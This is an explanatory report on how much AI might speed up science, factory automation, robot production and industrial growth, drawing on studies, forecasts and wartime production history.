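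A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the related RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of papers about the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

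Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre could have found the system first and Anthropic's reply could still be accurate, because his work was unpublished. The public accounts don't establish whether his drafts reached the model through training. If they did, the 21-hour figure would leave out years of human work that the search depended on. If they didn't, Claude independently found something that specialists also thought worth years of study, which would be good evidence that it can search well.

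Either way, the gain for science is how much earlier Anthropic announced the finding than people would have published it without AI. That gap may be short. Besides the Copenhagen group, a Stanford University team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Anthropic's chief executive. The search shows that AI can examine far more candidates in a day than a person can, but it isn't yet clear how much sooner biology will have a useful new tool as a result.

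### Beginners with AI advice

All these projects relied on skilled laboratory staff or well-developed automation. AI-directed labour would often involve people with much less experience, and the best evidence on them is less encouraging. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The trial was a biosecurity study of whether AI could help beginners with work that might be misused. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete a set of tasks without human guidance. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models.

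Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect in either direction.

The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days earlier on average. This is the trial's only clear sign of greater speed, and it could be partly luck because Hong and colleagues compared completion times for several tasks.

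After the planned analysis, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. If 30 of 100 beginners would succeed without AI, about 43 would succeed with it. But the 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62 times as likely, or from 22 to 79 of those 100 beginners, so the data are compatible with AI having no effect or even reducing success. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps, which makes a modest benefit more plausible than none.

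This result is much weaker than the one from the cleanroom, perhaps because the cleanroom goggles caught mistakes automatically, while participants in the trial had to notice that something was wrong, describe or photograph it, and judge whether the answer made sense. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching a person's hands than by reading. The AI users also became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping.

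The trial used models from mid-2025, so its results don't show what later ones would achieve. Wrong technical answers caused some of the trouble. Better models should make fewer of these errors, but people would still need practice. We would learn much more about AI-directed labour from a trial that gave one group a chatbot, another goggles and a third a human instructor than from another test of chatbots alone.

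### A national target

Evidence about whole research organisations is harder to find. MIT disowned a widely cited 2024 paper that reported large gains from AI in materials discovery, so forecasters should not rely on its figures.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* nevertheless aims to connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets, and to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. According to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE expects Genesis Mission to double R&D productivity over next decade* (2026), Genesis Mission director Darío Gil applied the doubling goal to the country's "trillion-dollar-a-year R&D engine".

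Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7% a year. If research productivity rose steadily at that rate while spending and everything else stayed the same, the decade would bring about 14 years of progress at the old pace. R&D would be 1.4 times as fast on average and twice as fast by the end. Such a doubling is ambitious for a government programme but far below the tenfold speed-up that Amodei expects in biology.

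So far, the Genesis Mission's visible progress is in organisation and money. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) reports that the Department of Energy had chosen the mission's scientific challenges by February. The department has announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners, which is less than 0.1% of annual US R&D spending. On 22 July, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced nearly 300 projects, the first from its main call for applications.

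Some of the activity would have happened anyway. The American Institute of Physics reported that an early round of awards appeared to mix new work with AI projects the department had already planned, including some from funding calls that opened in 2024. Around the same time, the department commissioned a platform at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that can run experiments on microbes autonomously, and the energy secretary said the platform would support the mission.

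Doubling "productivity and impact" is also a vague goal. In *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, the Institute for Progress urges the department to offer quantifiable outcomes and Congress to demand clarity about the concrete goals. One useful measure would be how long a national laboratory takes to go from proposing a new material to confirming its properties, since the number of experiments could double without producing a usable material any sooner. The department would need to record that time for comparable projects with and without the new tools.

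## How much factory work could robots take over while people still do the rest?

Building more machines requires physical labour in factories, in mines and on building sites. The share of this labour that robots could take over depends on the tasks those jobs involve. Damon Binder published a breakdown by task in July 2026, with figures to support his argument that a few tasks left to people would not hold growth back for long.

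### What the work consists of

Binder first worked out which industries an economy would need if it existed only to build more robots and computer chips. He took the US input-output table, the official record of what each industry buys from the others, and replaced all human labour with robots and chips, using his estimates of their cost. Construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers dominate the resulting economy. Consumer goods and most services nearly disappear, so the economy's growth rate doesn't depend on whether machines can replace waiters or doctors.

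He then looked up the occupations in these industries in O*NET, a US government database that divides each job into detailed work activities. He weighted every activity by the number of people who do it and sorted the activities by what it would take to automate them.

| What the task needs | Share | What could replace the person |
|---|---|---|
| No body, or the task becomes unnecessary | about 53% | AI that handles records, paperwork and coordination |
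| Operating a vehicle or machine | 6% | Sensors and AI control on the same machine |
| Inspecting or measuring | 8% | Fixed instruments, or a drone that carries them |
| Movement and dexterity | 33% | Robots |

About half of the manual work in the last row takes place in factories. Another 32% is field work, mostly outdoors, and 18% is done by workers who maintain and repair equipment.

Companies have already automated some machine operation. Waymo runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities, and mines increasingly use driverless haul trucks. Waymo has to map each new city and write software for it, but Binder expects a more capable AI to make this work unnecessary.

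Binder classified the tasks himself, and someone else might classify them differently. Gao and Huang (2026) offer a partial check. They used AI agents and 31 human experts to split 1,961 O*NET activities into 15,817 smaller actions. On their automation index, planning and design scored 0.499 on average, while physical work with tools scored only 0.054. These scores support a sharp divide between desk work and manual work, but they don't measure how much a robot could do if it were controlled much better.

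A bigger problem is that Binder's weights are based on the number of workers, not the hours they spend on each activity. If four of the ten activities listed for a machinist are manual, the method treats the job as 40% manual, even if the machinist spends 80% of the day on those four. The manual share of working time could therefore be well above a third.

On Binder's shares, a third of the work is manual, so output could triple if everyone moved to that work and machines, materials and energy kept up. The last column below uses an assumed 60% share of hours for manual work, divided among factory, field and repair work in the same proportions.

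| Work that people still do | Possible growth on Binder's shares | Possible growth if manual work takes 60% of hours |
|---|---|---|
| All manual work | 3.0 times | 1.7 times |
| Field work and repair | 6.1 times | 3.3 times |
| Repair only | 17 times | 9.3 times |

In both columns, having robots do the factory tasks doubles the room for growth. Robots could make a large difference without mastering repair or construction, so the easiest half of manual work deserves the most attention.

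### Why robot arms do so few jobs

Most industrial robot arms repeat a fixed sequence of movements in a fixed place because they lack judgement. Engineers have to plan every movement and arrange the surroundings so that each part arrives in the same position. According to Binder, this integration work costs several times as much as the arm.

Suppose a robot arm costs $20,000 and integration another $60,000, and the arm replaces a worker who costs $60,000 a year. If the product stays the same, the arm pays for itself in 16 months. If the product changes every six months and each change needs the integration work again, the company spends $120,000 a year to save $60,000, so it keeps the worker. If AI cuts the cost of each change to $5,000, the company spends $10,000 a year on changes, and the arm is well worth buying.

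City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that small manufacturers whose production lines often switch between products still load and unload machines by hand, because a conventional robot arm can't adapt directly when the tools change.

AI could also handle exceptions. A process that works 99.9% of the time still needs somebody to watch for the one time in a thousand that it fails. An AI that recognises problems could do this without steering the robot arm at every moment. Binder expects arms to run on a mix of fixed programs, which AI may have written, and direct AI control, with the most powerful models used when needed.

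Some integration costs would remain, because somebody still has to make and fit hardware such as new grippers, parts feeders and safety fences. In car plants designed around people, rebuilding the hall for conventional automation often costs more than the robot, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. This is the main reason carmakers are interested in humanoids, which could in principle work in the existing building.

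### Cables, cramped spaces and new buildings

Wire harnesses are Binder's clearest example of factory work that machines can't yet do. A harness is the bundle of cables that connects the electrical parts of a car or an appliance. Machines can cut, strip, crimp and tape the wires, but no machine lays out a complete harness. Cables have no fixed shape, almost every model needs a different harness, and cheap labour has given companies little reason to automate the work. City News Service reports that humanoid robots are not expected to assemble harnesses for at least eight years.

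Fabric is similarly difficult, because a robot can distort it by gripping too hard or drop it by gripping too lightly. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes trials of sewing-room robots from Aitu, a Chinese company. Aitu says the robots separate two pieces of cloth successfully 97% of the time, for one type of fabric and one category of product, and estimates that a robot would pay for itself in about 18 months. So robots can handle some soft materials, though a clothing factory handles many fabrics.

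In repair work, AI could find the fault, but somebody still has to reach and fix it, perhaps by joining a connector by feel behind a panel or turning a stiff bolt from an awkward position. A person braced against something solid can push about three times as hard as one standing free, and a robot would likewise need something to clamp itself to.

Binder's main answer is to change the equipment so that a technician or robot could pull out a whole failed module and send it to a workshop, where repair is much easier. Factories could also build and test complete power rooms, then deliver them to the site as single units. Data centres and airlines already do some of this. This approach helps least with existing machinery, which was designed for human hands. An economy trying to expand within a few years would depend heavily on that machinery.

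His argument about construction is less well supported. He argues that most of the work is coarse and heavy, that machines already supply the force, and that nobody has built a general construction robot because no software could have run it. But he says he has not graded the tasks one by one, which would be necessary to settle the question. Excavators may soon dig without drivers, but fitting pipes and cables inside a finished shell is more like repair than digging.

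Binder guesses that if we had to automate everything with today's machines, we would fail at a few percent of tasks and find a larger share awkward. People could do those tasks in the meantime, with AI directing anyone new to them.

### Do robots need better hands?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that no robot hand has yet shown general dexterity. He also argues that today's humanoids will not learn it, because human skill relies on a rich sense of touch that the robots' developers don't try to reproduce.

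Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* compares human and robot hands, using figures largely from an article on the blog Construction Physics. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while two recent robot hands have 17 and 94 sensors. An average man can lift at least 20 kg with each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry 9 kg and a well-known five-fingered hand from the company Shadow can carry 4 kg.

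The magazine also doubts that smarter AI would close the gap quickly. Language models learned from an enormous amount of text, and no comparable data exists for physical movement. Developers have to test better robot control methods on robots, where failures are slow and expensive, whereas they can test better AI research methods on a computer. Britain's research agency ARIA is funding work on artificial skin, artificial muscles and joints that need fewer gearboxes. An AI could suggest where to put the sensors in a new skin, but simulation is a poor substitute for testing how the skin holds up after a month of hard use.

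A reader objected in the comments that an AI that had really overtaken people could operate existing robots directly, without waiting for a research programme to produce new control software. The reader argued that people learn to work an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, and such an AI should do at least as well.

Binder makes much the same argument, citing recordings made to train robots, in which people steer simple grippers through household and tabletop tasks. The recordings show that the hardware can physically do the work, but they include few examples of tool use or heavy force. Binder thinks this matters little in a factory, where engineers can attach the tool directly to the machine.

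He replies to Brooks that most tasks don't need a good hand. People whose fingertips have been numbed become clumsy but can still lift a full glass. Some people farm, weld and work in construction with a split-hook prosthesis, which is two rigid fingers on a cable. These examples are good evidence that crude grippers can do a great deal under intelligent control, but weaker evidence about speed and cost. Hook wearers also get help from a human shoulder and from feeling the pull of the cable.

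Recent results suggest that better training data can make current robot hardware much more capable. The robot maker Figure reported in September that its humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never seen, on tasks such as folding towels and making beds. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, a model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour completed only 9%. If the result holds up outside the company, robots can learn from recordings of people at work, even with hands quite unlike ours. But a robot that fails nearly half its trials is still far from useful in a factory.

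Inference Magazine's argument is strongest against the idea that AI would soon do *all* physical work. The magazine accepts that better control would let existing robots do some valuable tasks. The open question for the years before full automation is how many, and neither Binder's videos nor a count of touch receptors is enough to estimate a percentage.

### When could AI do without people?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about the end of this process. Cotra works at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, and Lee is a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years. They discuss what Cotra calls *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI systems with enough mines, factories, power plants and robots to keep growing in number even if every human died.

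Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree first about what is wrong with today's humanoids. Cotra suspects that the main problem is the AI controlling them, as it was with self-driving cars. If so, better AI would make robots already in use much more valuable. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. He mentions hands, but puts at least as much weight on durability and repair, because a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is worthless to most employers, while a person can work for decades.

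More durable robots need far fewer people to repair them. If a million robots each break down once a week and each repair takes four hours, repairing them takes 100,000 people working 40 hours a week. If each robot breaks down once a year, it takes about 1,900 people.

Lee's favourite example is Starship, which makes small wheeled robots that deliver lunches. Six years ago the robots seemed to work well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but the robots are still not everywhere, which he tentatively blames on repairs, maintenance labour and thin profits. This is only one company, and its robots had nothing like the AI that Cotra expects, but the example shows that a working prototype can be many years from mass use.

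Cotra and Lee also disagreed about how many people would still be needed. Cotra asked whether an AI civilisation with millions of robots might need only thousands of people. Lee thought it would need far more, possibly tens of millions, because the leftover tasks are scattered across the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, somebody has to be there to do it.

Lee's point exposes a weakness in calculations like the table of possible growth above. If people still do one percent of the work at a station, that is about five minutes of an eight-hour shift. In a factory with a hundred similar stations, one person can spend the day going between them. At a remote mine or a telephone pole, the same five minutes may require a full-time employee or a long drive. Robots would therefore save more labour in large plants than in dispersed work, even if they could do 99% of the tasks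 in both.

Another obstacle is knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks stay behind, and thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart production. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, because doing so is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

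Lee and Binder disagree much less about the period before self-sufficiency. Lee agrees that AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way. He also concedes, in line with much of Binder's view, that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if engineers redesigned machines to suit them, for instance with bigger knobs.

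Lee would change his mind if the number of humanoids rose quickly while their cost and repair needs fell. If specialised robots spread and humanoids did not, he would conclude that people were still essential. Cotra wants a map of everything involved in making chips and power, showing what people still do at each step, so that forecasters could track the number of human tasks as it falls.

### Robots at work in 2026

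Specialised robots are spreading steadily. Factories had five million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China.

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
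|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

China also has by far the largest stock of factory robots, around 2 million according to the IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). American factories had 393,700 in 2024, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025). If better AI control made existing arms more useful, China would have about five times as many improved robots as the United States before either country built another.

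Factories still have far fewer robots than workers. *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026) gives 267 robots per 10,000 employees in Western Europe, or about one for every 37, compared with 204 in North America and 131 in Asia. Robots are also concentrated in a few industries. Figures in *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (Xinhua, 2026) imply that electronics, cars, and metal and machinery took 72% of China's new robots. Better software could make existing robot arms much more useful, but there are too few of them to take over half of the world's manual work.

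Humanoids are much rarer, and estimates of their number vary widely. For 2025, the IFR counted about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use, according to The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate of more than 13,000 from the research firm Omdia, and the research firm IDC (2026) gives more than 18,000. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) counted 22,000 worldwide, but Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports that the head of a Chinese industry body claimed over 40,000 from China alone.

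Robot counts differ partly because they use different definitions. The IFR leaves out consumer and military robots. The Chinese maker Unitree objects to counting wheeled robots, which help put its rival Agibot in first place, according to *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

Most of these machines don't do productive work. According to Counterpoint, over 60% of the humanoids shipped in early 2026 went to entertainment or to research and data collection, and another 19% greeted or guided visitors. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots in six months. Factories install about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots every six months.

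The humanoids that do work in factories usually repeat one task at one station. A few sites have published speeds.

| Site | Task | Robot | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing plant, China | Loading parts | 35–40 seconds | about 15 seconds |
| Plastics plant near Madrid | Moving parts from a conveyor to a crate | about 15 seconds | 5 seconds or less |
| Seat-belt line, China | Tapping holes | 12.9 seconds at best | about 18 seconds |
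| BMW plant, South Carolina | Placing sheet metal for welding | about 50 seconds | not published |

The Madrid figures come from Le Café du Geek's *On a vu un robot humanoïde travailler dans une usine automobile*, whose reporters timed the robot themselves during a visit. They noted that an ordinary six-axis arm could have done the same job. The only robot in the table that beat a person was drilling threads into identical aluminium parts, a kind of work that already suited machines.

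A slow robot can still be useful if it works long hours. At 37.5 seconds a part, a robot running around the clock would load about 2,300 parts a day, compared with 1,920 for a person who took 15 seconds a part and worked an eight-hour shift without pausing. But the robots at the bearing plant ran for only about 1,000 hours in a year, roughly half a full-time employee's hours. No company has yet publicly documented the financial return on a humanoid on an assembly line, according to volny.centrum.cz. Renault says human dexterity and quick decisions remain irreplaceable, but it plans to have 350 humanoids at work by the end of 2027.

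### What people do in an almost automatic factory

A few "lights-out" factories run with nobody on the floor. Binder distinguishes running such a plant from the harder problem of installing, maintaining and repairing its equipment. Lee supposes that chip plants have already automated most of their routine work, but they still need people on the night shift who know how to fix a particular machine. In other plants, people carry parts between automatic stations. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that his company's robots perform single steps well but cannot run a whole production flow without people.

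The number of people still needed depends heavily on how often the machines fail. The bearing plant has adapted 15 robots to 15 workstations, and they succeed slightly more than 98% of the time. At 98%, a robot that loads 96 parts an hour fails about twice an hour. If all 15 ran at once and every failure needed a person, somebody would have to step in about every two minutes. At 99.9%, somebody would have to step in about every 40 minutes, and one attendant could look after many more machines.

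## How quickly could factories be converted or built?

Robots can add to output only once they and the factories that make them exist. The best-documented factory expansion took place in the United States during the Second World War, with human planners and very little automation.

### American aircraft and ships, 1939–1944

American factories made 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. The table's 1940 figure comes from General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020), and its 1942 and 1943 figures come from MiGFlug, a commercial aviation blog.

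| Year | Military aircraft built | Growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 921 | |
| 1940 | about 6,000 | 6.5 times |
| 1942 | about 47,000 | 2.8 times a year |
| 1943 | about 85,000 | 1.8 times |
| 1944 | about 96,000 | 1.1 times |

Total weight is a better measure of aircraft output than the number of planes, because a heavy bomber takes far more work to build than a small trainer. *How to Build 300,000 Airplanes in Five Years* (Potter, 2024) reports that the weight of aircraft produced rose 64-fold between 1939 and 1944, which means it doubled every ten months on average.

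The industry managed this mainly by expanding. Airframe makers employed 59,000 people in 1940 and 939,000 in 1943. The floor space of engine factories grew from 1.7 million to 75 million square feet. The rest of the country supplied the people, metal and machinery. So one favoured industry can double within a year under human management, but a whole economy has no outside pool of workers and materials to draw on.

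Merchant shipbuilding grew even faster for a time. American yards delivered ships with a combined carrying capacity of about 1 million tons in 1941, 8 million in 1942 and 19 million in 1943.

Car companies needed most of a year to switch to new products. General Motors began converting five plants to naval aircraft in January 1942. Its first fighter flew about eight months later, but it did not produce large numbers until 1943. New plants took longer. Ford broke ground for its Willow Run bomber plant in spring 1941, finished its first bombers in autumn 1942 and took until 1944 to reach full production. The plant eventually produced more airframe weight in a year than any earlier plant, according to the Aerospace Industries Association.

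The start was slow for several reasons. Potter notes that American plans had assumed any future war would be smaller than the First World War. Machine tools, which cut and shape metal, ran short because every new plant needed them at once. Aircraft required high-grade aluminium, which Smithsonian magazine reports came partly from new refineries and extra bauxite mining. Aircraft designs also kept changing, as Potter discussed on the podcast EconTalk. Better planners could have ordered machine tools earlier and made fewer design changes, but they would still have had to wait for the refineries.

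### Learning by experience

Before the war, workers put each aircraft together in one place, largely by hand. Potter writes that aircraft cost about 30 to 40 times as much per pound to build as cars. Moving to assembly lines brought a large gain that an industry can make only once. Makers of humanoid robots may still be able to make that gain, since they build robots in small numbers with a lot of custom engineering.

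Repeating a design also saved labour. In yards building standard cargo ships, labour hours per ship fell by roughly 12 to 24% each time the number built doubled. At 20% per doubling, the 64th ship takes about a quarter as many hours as the first.

Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* applies a similar rule to humanoids, assuming that their cost falls by 20% with each doubling of production, as the cost of solar energy did. A thousandfold increase in production, or ten doublings, would then cut the price from $100,000 to about $10,000. Forethought collected estimates for other industries and gives almost the same rate for the whole economy, with costs halving every three doublings. Its only estimate for robots is much more optimistic, with costs halving every doubling, but it comes from ARK Invest, an investment firm that didn't provide the raw data.

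It is unclear how much of the wartime gain came from repetition. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning By Necessity*, points out that most of the evidence shows only that productivity and past output rose together. The yards and factories were also installing better equipment at the time. In the published version of the study, Ilzetzki (2024) used newly digitised records from aircraft plants to study what happened when the military's needs shifted between types of aircraft. Extra demand raised productivity, mainly in plants that were already short of capacity. These plants improved their methods, bought more parts from other firms and reduced absenteeism.

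The plants could presumably have made some of these improvements earlier, but made them only under wartime pressure. An AI manager might find such improvements without a war. A forecaster should not count the same improvements twice, as both a gain from AI direction and learning by experience.

### How long a factory takes today

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, compared recent projects.

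| Project | Time |
|---|---|
| New factory in China, at best | 6–9 months |
| New factory in China, usually | 10–12 months |
| New factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more |
| Refitting an American car plant | 6–10 months |

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Ford took eight to ten months to refit a plant in Louisville for electric vehicles, about as long as General Motors took to fly its first fighter in 1942. Since a new plant in China can be built about as quickly as an old one can be refitted, refitting is most useful in the West, where it could save more than a year.

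China builds factories faster than the West does, which shows that Western build times are not physical minimums. Permits, working practices and the distance to suppliers probably explain much of the difference. AI could prepare a permit application overnight, but officials would still have to approve it, and neighbours could still challenge it in court.

Supply chains are also longer than in the 1940s. A reader of Todd's article argued that the usual bottleneck is the supply of materials and parts rather than the factory. A car plant has to stop if it runs out of memory chips, and the largest plants depend on several tiers of suppliers, often spread over a region. Wartime planners also faced shortages, but no bomber needed a part that only a handful of extremely complicated factories could make.

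### Could car plants make a billion robots a year?

Todd bases his estimate on weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg. If converted factories produced half as much weight, they could make about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks reaching that rate might take less than five years. He presents this as an order-of-magnitude estimate, asks readers who know manufacturing for corrections, and expects a far slower expansion if car plants can't be used.

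An estimate based on floor space is much lower. Denain and Rivière estimate that a car plant makes about 0.1 cars per square foot per year, and that a humanoid plant might make 0.09 robots. At that rate, all the world's car plants could produce around 80 million humanoids a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. This estimate is shaky too, because the 0.09 figure assumes that Agility, an American robot maker, will reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year at a plant that now makes 150 to 500.

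Parts would limit production sooner. A *reducer* is a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak motion into slow, strong motion at a joint. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million of these a year, enough for 500,000 robots. A billion robots would need 2,000 times as many. Reducers don't require clean rooms, and Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged, still far less than 2,000-fold.

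Their forecast assumes that demand jumps at the end of 2027 and that ordinary human managers run the expansion. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Making 10 million a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space and 40,000 to 120,000 workers. Wartime America added over 70 million square feet for aircraft engines alone and hired far more people, so providing the buildings and staff looks manageable.

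In a reply to Todd, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that an all-out effort under human management could raise humanoid production about tenfold a year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. He modeled this on wartime aircraft, but American warplane production rose only about 100-fold in five years, far less than the 100,000-fold rise he guessed for robots. Very fast growth is easier from a tiny base, as the jump in 1940 shows, and would be much harder to sustain once robot makers were buying a large share of the world's motors and gears.

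Kokotajlo also guessed that superintelligent AI, in charge at every level, could reach a billion a year in about one year. He argues that some companies already work several times faster than rivals facing the same bottlenecks, and that such an AI would outdo the best of these companies by at least as much. This is a good reason to expect AI to improve on the wartime record, but it doesn't establish a figure as specific as one year.

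| Forecast | Humanoids | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière, plausible case | 5–10 million a year | 3 years after demand jumps |
| Todd | about 1 billion a year | perhaps under 5 years |
| Kokotajlo, human managers | 1 billion a year | 5 years |
| Kokotajlo, superintelligent AI | 1 billion a year | about 1 year |
| Lee | 100 million to 1 billion in total | 10–20 years after a working prototype |

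The last row comes from the conversation between Cotra and Lee, and Lee would count the time only from when a robot has all the abilities of a human worker. Much of the remaining disagreement is about growth after the first few million. If production reached 5 to 10 million a year and then grew 2.8-fold a year, as American fighter production did in the war, it would reach 39 to 78 million a year two years later. To reach Todd's billion in that time, production would have to grow roughly tenfold each year.

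### How long would robots take to pay for themselves?

Once robots do most of the work of making robots, their doubling time matters more than output in any particular year. Forethought estimated the doubling time in two ways, assuming today's hardware and plenty of AI to control it.

Davidson and Hadshar first compared what factories produce in a year with the value of the factories themselves. They write that American manufacturing produced $2.6bn of value in 2022 with $5.4bn of physical capital. These figures must be in trillions, since the whole economy produced about $26 trillion that year and manufacturing accounts for roughly a tenth of it. The misprint doesn't change the result, because only the ratio matters. Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives a doubling time of about two years. (Their summary table has the fraction upside down, but their worked example has it the right way up.)

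They then shorten this to a year or less, mainly by applying their factor of 2 to 4 for the gains from AI control. The weakness of the method is that most factories don't make machines. The $2.6 trillion includes the output of bakeries, for example, which can't be used to build robots.

Their second method asks how soon a robot would earn back its price. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. With the threefold gain from working day and night and a twofold gain from AI control, a robot's work is worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it pays for itself in

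$$\frac{100{,}000}{240{,}000} \approx 0.42 \text{ years, or 5 months.}$$

Davidson and Hadshar consider this too short. Today's price includes only a small charge for the factory, because the owner spreads its cost over many years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, the industry would have to double its number of factories every year too.

Suppose $10,000 of the robot's original price covers factories and equipment that the owner pays off over ten years. With yearly doubling, that part rises tenfold to $100,000, so the robot costs $190,000 and takes 9.5 months to pay for itself. Slower doubling would lower the cost. The payback time and the doubling time are equal at about 10 months, or at about 15 months if factories accounted for $30,000 of the original price.

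Building factories faster also costs more. A new factory usually takes one to two years to build, so doubling in five months would require building factories in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen their estimate of the doubling time to one or two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less by assuming that human cognitive labour makes up half the price of a robot and that AI would do that work almost for free.

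The paper gives this method less weight, and the method is seriously flawed because it values a robot's work at today's wages, which would probably fall once hundreds of millions of robots were competing for the same jobs. The paper's estimate of the initial doubling time also varies, from around a year in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix. It notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

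### Binder's calculation

Binder avoids the bakery problem by tracing the whole supply chain. His method is easiest to follow in an imaginary economy that makes only steel and machines. A machine in a steelworks makes 20 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a machine factory builds two new machines a year, using 10 tonnes of steel for each.

Suppose the economy has 100 machines, half in steelworks and half in machine works. In a year, the steelworks make 1,000 tonnes of steel, exactly enough for the machine works to build 100 new machines. The economy then has 200 machines, and it can keep doubling every year if it splits them evenly each time. No other split would let it keep growing faster, because one industry would run short of what the other supplies.

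Binder makes this calculation for 398 American industries in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of technical posts. He uses the input-output table from his breakdown of tasks, again replacing workers with robots (at $30,000 each) and chips, and adds official figures on each industry's equipment and how fast it wears out. The table in this section shows his growth rates as doubling times, and each row adds to the rows above it.

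| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants staffed day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

All the physical obstacles together add less than half a year to the doubling time, while consumption roughly doubles it. Such an economy's growth rate would therefore depend heavily on how much of its output people wanted to consume.

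### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy makes too few of the goods used to produce other goods. Machinery is 1.1% of American output but would be 17.1% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Construction would rise from 4.7% to 19.5%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. The wartime shortage of machine tools would recur on a much larger scale.

To see how this affects growth, suppose the two-industry economy has 90 machines in steelworks, where they mostly supply consumer goods, and only 10 in machine works. Owners can't move installed machines, so they put each new one where it is most useful.

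| Year | Machines in steelworks | Machines in machine works | New machines built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| 4 | 180 | 180 | 360 |

The total grows by 20% in the first year and 50% in the second, then doubles every year. Steel production doesn't rise until the fourth year, because steel is already plentiful and the first new machines are worth more elsewhere.

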